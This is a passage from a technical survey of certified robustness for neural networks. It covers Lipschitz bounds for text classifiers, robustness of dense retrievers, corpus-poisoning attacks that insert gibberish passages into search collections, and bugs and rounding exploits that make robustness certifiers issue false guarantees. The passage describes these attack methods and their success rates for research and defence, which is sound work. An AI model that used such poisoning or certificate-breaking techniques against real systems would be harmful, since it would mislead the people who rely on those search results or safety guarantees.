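To multiply the layers' constants, they need a distance that also works for sequences of vectors, so they extend the Levenshtein distance. Replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors, and inserting or deleting one adds its length. The constant of the lookup step is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater. For the convolution, they add the norms of the weight matrices, one for each position in its window, because one character can affect every window that contains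 it. During training, they divide each layer by its constant. If the margin is 2.5 and can change by at most 1 per edit, two edits can't change the answer.

The table shows their results for news topics (AG-News), film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and fake-news detection. For each dataset, it gives the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

| Dataset | Clean | True accuracy, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Attacked, 2 edits | Certified, 2 edits |
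|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |

Unusually, the true robust accuracy is known here, because a program can try every possible single edit, up to 85,686 of them for an AG-News text. On that dataset, certified accuracy is 23 percentage points below true robust accuracy. The gap is much smaller on Fake-News, but those results come from only 50 documents. By the group's own timings, computing the certificate was about 900 to 138,000 times faster than trying every edit, which is less than the "4 to 7 orders of magnitude" they claim.

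Constraining the Lipschitz constant severely reduces accuracy. On SST-2 validation data, the same kind of network reached 86.1% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy without the constraint, compared with 65.6% and 10.7% with it. A classifier that always gives the more common answer would score 55.7% on both measures. Penalizing the constant instead did no better. Depending on the penalty's strength, the networks either had almost no certified accuracy or gave nearly the same output for every input.

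Longer texts were easier to certify, as the TF-IDF results would suggest. The certified AG-News texts averaged 259 characters and the others 228.

The method doesn't yet extend to transformers. Besides the problem with attention, most transformers use a tokeniser that groups characters into tokens before passing them to the network. One typo can change how the tokeniser divides a word, replacing one token with several, and Abad Rocamora's group know of no Lipschitz constant for that step.

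### Typos and synonyms in search queries

Without certificates, we can learn how text search behaves only by testing it. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tested eight networks that embed queries and documents. Six are built on large language models, and the other two, Contriever and BGE-M3, are smaller, older designs. The researchers changed the queries at random and measured the relative drop in nDCG@10, a score that rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results.

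On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, one misspelt word lowered the score by about 42% for Contriever and 17% for BGE-M3. The drop was 6% to 12% for three general-purpose retrievers based on language models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE), but about 27% for two that specialise in reasoning. Replacing a word with a synonym lowered the score by 22% to 27% across all the models, and paraphrasing lowered it by 13% to 20%.

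Some synonyms were poor. For instance, "when did the apple iphone se come out" became "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". The drops therefore partly reflect damaged queries. But the changes were random, and an attacker who chose them could cause larger drops.

Short queries seem the most fragile. Paraphrasing reduced performance by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where queries average 17.6 words, compared with 6 words on MS MARCO. TF-IDF has the same weakness. Replacing one word in a query of six equally weighted words moves the normalised vector by 0.58, four times as far as in a text of 100 words.

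Li's group also tested whether spectral norms predict robustness. They averaged the norms of each network's main weight matrices and compared the averages with the drops. The correlation for misspellings was 0.35 on Natural Questions, 0.47 on MS MARCO and 0.21 on HotpotQA, and no correlation in the analysis was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against the Lipschitz constant itself as a predictor of robustness, because with seven retrievers only a correlation above about 0.75 would be significant, and an average of layer norms is a poor guide to L or the margins.

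How closely the document vectors crowd together was a better predictor, with a correlation with the drop from misspellings of 0.92 on Natural Questions and 0.91 on MS MARCO. This fits the theory, since crowded vectors leave small margins. But when the group trained a small model to spread its vectors out, lowering their average cosine similarity from 0.80 to 0.14 on one dataset, it didn't become consistently more robust. Perhaps the vectors of changed queries also moved farther, offsetting the wider margins.

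### Documents written by an attacker

An attacker who can add documents isn't limited to small changes. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, start with a 50-token passage and repeatedly replace one token to bring the passage's vector closer to those of many known queries. The resulting passage is gibberish, but against Contriever without fine-tuning, one such passage among 2.7 million reached the top 20 results for about 80% of new queries on Natural Questions. They also cut the time needed to generate a passage from four hours to 15 minutes.

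The 2026 study repeated the attack on its eight retrievers. The table shows how often at least one of 50 inserted passages reached the top 20 for a new query.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (fine-tuned) | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
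| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever ranks documents by dot product without dividing by length, so a passage can rank highly because its vector is long. GTE's zeros show only that this attack failed, and the reason isn't clear from the group's tests or GTE's published details. The attacker also needs the network's weights. Passages written for one retriever reached another's top 20 results for fewer than 1% of queries, although the group didn't try attacks that first train a copy of the target.

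As with new images in a shop's catalogue, no Lipschitz bound can rule out attacks that insert new documents, because a new document isn't a small change to an existing one. If one network embeds queries and documents in the same way, an attacker who guesses a query can insert a document containing exactly those words, and it will have the same vector as the query.

A small L could help the attacker if it draws the query vectors together, because one passage can then lie close to many of them. On MS MARCO, the inserted passages succeeded more often against retrievers whose document vectors were closer together, with a correlation of 0.91. The study reports no comparable result for the other two collections.

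## Attacks on constrained models and audits of their guarantees

Since a single counterexample refutes a certificate, attacks can show that a guarantee is false, but they cannot show that a model is safe.

### A certifier that approved a fragile model

A certification program can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published code for GloRo, the method that adds an artificial class to penalise small margins. They trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with a clean accuracy of 98.45%, then rescaled its weights without changing its predictions. GloRo's code gave it a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius changed the predictions for 8,682 of the certified images. The test set has 10,000 images, so the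 true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

The group repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel, so the network's Lipschitz constant stays the same. GloRo's code estimates each layer's norm by power iteration, which rescales a vector to length 1 in every round. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing. This makes no difference for weights of ordinary size. But if a layer consists of a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one round shrinks a vector of length 1 to 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ gives a length of 0.09 instead of 1. The code put this layer's norm at 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low, and the error is larger for smaller weights.

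A second flaw was that the code mishandled ties. When computing the artificial class's score, it should have left out only the winning class, but it left out every class with the same score as the winner. If all the scores were equal, no class remained, so the artificial class got a score of minus infinity and the code certified the answer at every radius. The true radius of such an input is zero, because it lies exactly on the boundary between classes. Tobler's group confirmed that an attacker could find such inputs for three image classifiers. A third flaw was that weights of about 10⁻³⁸ caused rounding errors, which made the code compute L = 0 and certify everything.

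These flaws are most serious when an attacker supplies the model or the input. Tobler and colleagues also wrote a replacement certifier and proved its code correct with Dafny, a program verifier. On three networks trained normally with GloRo, the share of images the replacement certified was at most 0.3 percentage points lower than with the original code, so the flaws had little effect on these networks' scores.

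### Bounding the norm from above

Even a bug-free program overstates the certified radius if it stops power iteration too early. A poor starting vector can make the error much larger. For the matrix diag(3, 0.5) and the starting vector (0, 1), every iteration estimates the spectral norm as 0.5 instead of 3, so the radius is six times too large. A random start makes this exact case unlikely, but a vector close to (0, 1) still needs extra iterations.

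*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never less than the largest singular value.

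The method then replaces W with WᵀW n times, squaring every singular value each time. The 2ⁿ-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the norm of the original W. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum of squares in the Frobenius norm. For W = [[2, 1], [0, 1]], whose norm is 2.2882, the bounds after zero, one and two steps are 2.449, 2.300 and 2.2884. The first three estimates from power iteration were 2.000, 2.280 and 2.2881.

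Stopping Gram iteration early gives a smaller certified radius but never an invalid one. The bound is loosest when all the singular values are equal, as in an orthogonal matrix. For a 512 × 512 orthogonal matrix, the bound starts at 22.6 and falls to 1.0008 after 12 steps, while the true value is 1.

Rounding could still push the computed bound below the true norm. Tobler's group avoid this by using exact fractions, cutting them to 16 decimal places at each step and adding a bound on the resulting error. For their CIFAR-10 network, this took 19 hours. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does the time-consuming multiplications in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on the rounding error. This takes 19.5 seconds for the same network and gives almost identical norms.

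### Rounding inside the network

The proofs also assume that the network itself computes exactly, but real hardware rounds its results. Rounding can make an output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as run on hardware has no finite Lipschitz constant. Certificates usually have some slack, and Murray tested whether that slack is large enough to cover these jumps.

Murray found that even the Dafny-verified program issued false certificates for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii reached about 0.009. At the usual radii, an attack on the normally trained 32-bit networks found no false certificates for any test image. The attack could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny compared with most margins.

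An attacker who chooses the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and adjusted the final layer to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are spaced 1/16 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again can give 0.3125. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. The same method refuted 370 certificates for a CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9% of the total. The search was not exhaustive, so other certificates may also be false.

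Murray subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the margin before certifying. The bound has to cover every input within the radius, as well as the original image. For 32-bit networks, this lowers certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Also running the CIFAR-10 network in 64-bit arithmetic, to measure part of the error directly, raises its certified accuracy to 27.52%. For networks that run entirely in 64-bit arithmetic, the correction removes no certificates. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method can't certify any images.

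This matters for LipNeXt because Hu and colleagues train it in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits than the one Murray tested. Murray's program handles only fully connected networks, so it is unknown how many of LipNeXt's certificates would hold after a similar correction. Running the trained network in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic would reduce the rounding errors.

### Loose certificates and weak attacks

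A gap between certified and attacked accuracy can mean that the certificate is loose, the attack is weak, or both. *LipShiFT* (2025), which presents a transformer-based image classifier that uses shifts instead of attention, reports both accuracies at the same l2 radius of 36/255. It uses AutoAttack to measure attacked accuracy, and the LiResNet versions in this comparison were trained with generated images.

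| Network | Dataset | Clean | Certified | Attacked | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 64.4% | 71.3% | 6.9 |
| LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 78.1% | 82.3% | 4.2 |
| LipShiFT | CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 63.2% | 65.0% | 1.8 |
| LiResNet | CIFAR-100 | 62.1% | 50.1% | 55.5% | 5.4 |
| LiResNet | Tiny-ImageNet | 48.4% | 37.0% | 42.9% | 5.9 |
| LipShiFT | Tiny-ImageNet | 36.2% | 28.1% | 32.1% | 4.0 |

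If the certificates are valid, LiResNet's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 lies between 78.1% and 82.3%. LipShiFT has the smallest gap, but this may not mean that its bound is tighter. It estimates its Lipschitz constant by power iteration and multiplies the result by a factor below 1 to compensate for dropout. If the final value is too low, the certified accuracy is overstated.

Researchers can strengthen the attack and the certificate separately to find out whether a weak attack or a loose certificate explains a gap between attacked and certified accuracy. If more steps, more starting points or another attack method lowers attacked accuracy, the first attack was weak. An attack may also be weak if it does no better with a larger budget, as happened in the tests of LipSim. If many different attacks reach nearly the same accuracy, the certificate is more likely to be loose, though the attacks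 may all miss the same perturbations.

A local Lipschitz constant may certify images that a global one cannot. A complete verifier goes further by splitting the problem into cases until it either proves that the network's answer is stable or finds a counterexample. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses one such verifier, α,β-CROWN, alongside AutoAttack. If the verifier finishes for every image, no gap remains between the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy, but for large networks this would take far too long.

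The gap can be small even without a complete verifier. Tobler's group certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, and their attacks left the answer unchanged for 97.46%. These figures count stable answers whether or not they are correct. For the CIFAR-10 network in exact arithmetic, the program certified 46.1% of the images at a radius of 0.141, and Murray's attacks changed the answer for 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% are undecided, which Murray takes as a sign that the global bound is loose.

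Results from Chiron and colleagues suggest that certificates also become looser as the limit on L rises. With L = 128, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 was 0.8%, but accuracy under attack at the larger budget of 0.5 was 32.8%. A smaller budget gives the attacker fewer options, so the gap between attacked and certified accuracy at 0.14 should be at least 32 points. With L = 1, certified accuracy was 55.9% and clean accuracy was 63.1%, so the gap cannot exceed 7.2 points, because attacked accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Both networks faced the same suite of attacks, so a looser certificate is the more likely explanation for the larger gap at L = 128.

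The gap also grew with perturbation size in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which tested constrained networks that assign a class to every pixel and used the most successful of three attacks on each image. One reason is that the certificate allows for combinations of output changes that become harder to produce at larger sizes. The attacks may also have missed the worst perturbations.

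### Adversarial training and randomized smoothing

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing are the main alternatives to constraining L. They differ in what they guarantee and in when they need extra computation.

| Method | Guarantee | Extra work in training | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | An attack on every batch | One network run |
| Randomized smoothing | Holds with a chosen probability | Usually training on noisy images, or training a denoiser | Thousands to tens of thousands of runs |
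| Constrained network | Certain, apart from rounding | Constrained layers or updates | One network run |

Adversarial training searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss on each image, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The search is approximate, so the true worst-case loss may be higher. An attack with ten steps adds about ten forward and backward passes per batch. Brau and colleagues point out that many defences without guarantees looked effective until researchers improved the attacks.

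In tests by Chiron's group, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 87.0% on clean images and 61.9% under attack at an l2 budget of 0.5. The most robust constrained network in the comparison scored 76.9% and 53.0%. The ResNet-18 was more accurate on both measures, but its answers could not be certified.

Larger networks and generated images improve both adversarial training and Lipschitz-constrained training. In 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues used adversarial training to reach an attacked accuracy of about 85% at an l2 budget of 0.5. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at a slightly smaller radius of 108/255, or 0.42. The true gap in robustness may be much smaller, because attacked accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound. Comparing attacked accuracies would be fairer, but Hu's group does not report one for LipNeXt.

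Many papers on adversarial training instead use an l-infinity budget of 8/255, which lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight levels. Such a perturbation can have an l2 norm of up to 1.74, about twelve times the usual certified radius of 36/255. However, the l2 radius also allows some perturbations that the l-infinity budget does not, such as changing a single value by 36 levels.

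A network designed for one norm can do badly in another. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, Liang and Huang's attack cut the accuracy of a network with length-preserving convolutions to 8.4%, whereas Wang's group reached about 71% with a network trained for the l-infinity norm.

Randomized smoothing provides certificates. With the denoising method from Carlini's group, it certified about 54% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. But that method used networks pretrained on far more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

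The number of noisy copies of an image limits the radius that smoothing can certify, even when every copy receives the same label. If the true probability of that label is p, all n copies receive it with probability pⁿ. For n = 1,000, this probability is 0.1% when p = 0.9931, so a unanimous result rules out any lower p with a 0.1% risk of error. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.9931), or about 1.23. With 100,000 copies, it rises to 1.91.

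Hu's group argue that even a 0.1% risk is unacceptable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more copies. When 1,000 copies vote unanimously, however, cutting the risk to one in a million only reduces the radius from 1.23 to 1.10. The computation needed for each answer is the greater obstacle.

Smoothing certificates can also be loose. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of the gap between certified and attacked accuracy to the standard certificate, which doesn't use the network's existing smoothness. Adding estimated local Lipschitz constants brought certified accuracy closer to attacked accuracy, but the result is no longer a guarantee because the constants are only estimates. The attack may also have been too weak, since it didn't target the smoothed classifier directly.

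### Rotations, patches and changes of lighting

An l2 certificate covers few of the changes that a camera or a person with a sticker could cause. Turning one pixel from black to white changes each of its three colour values by 1, so the change has an l2 length of √3, or about 1.73. The usual radius of 36/255 allows each colour of one pixel to change by only 20 levels out of 255. A white sticker over a black square of 5 by 5 pixels makes a change of length 8.7.

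Small movements can be just as large in l2. If a CIFAR-10 image is black on the left and white on the right, shifting the edge by one pixel completely changes 32 pixels in all three color channels, an l2 distance of √96, or about 9.8. Rotating the image by 4 degrees moves pixels near the middle of each side by about one pixel.

A larger certified radius would not solve this problem. The two photographs of memory cards that differed only in the printed capacity were 10.7 apart. A classifier that distinguishes them can't have a radius above 5.35 for both, and the one-pixel shift is much longer than that.

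Simple changes of lighting are easier to handle because a single number can describe them. Brightening, for example, multiplies every colour value by the same factor. For a uniform grey image with values of 0.5, whose l2 length is 27.7, the usual radius of 0.141 covers a brightness increase of only about 0.5%. But a program can certify the image at several brightness levels. Between 80% and 120% brightness, the image moves 0.4 · 27.7, or about 11.1, in a straight line. Each certificate covers 0.282 of that line, so 40 evenly spaced copies are enough. If all of them receive the same label with a certified radius of at least 0.141, the label is the same at every brightness in that range.

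The same approach can work for rotations if the program uses a bound on how far the image moves in l2 per degree. It isn't practical for patches, because an attacker can choose every colour value in the patch separately. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 75 colour values, so the program would have to cover a 75-dimensional space instead of a line.

The attacks on constrained classifiers described above all limit the l2 or l-infinity norm of the perturbation, so we learn little from them about how well these networks withstand stickers, rotations or new lighting. Testing this would require attacks that search over the position and content of a sticker, the angle of rotation or the brightness of the image.
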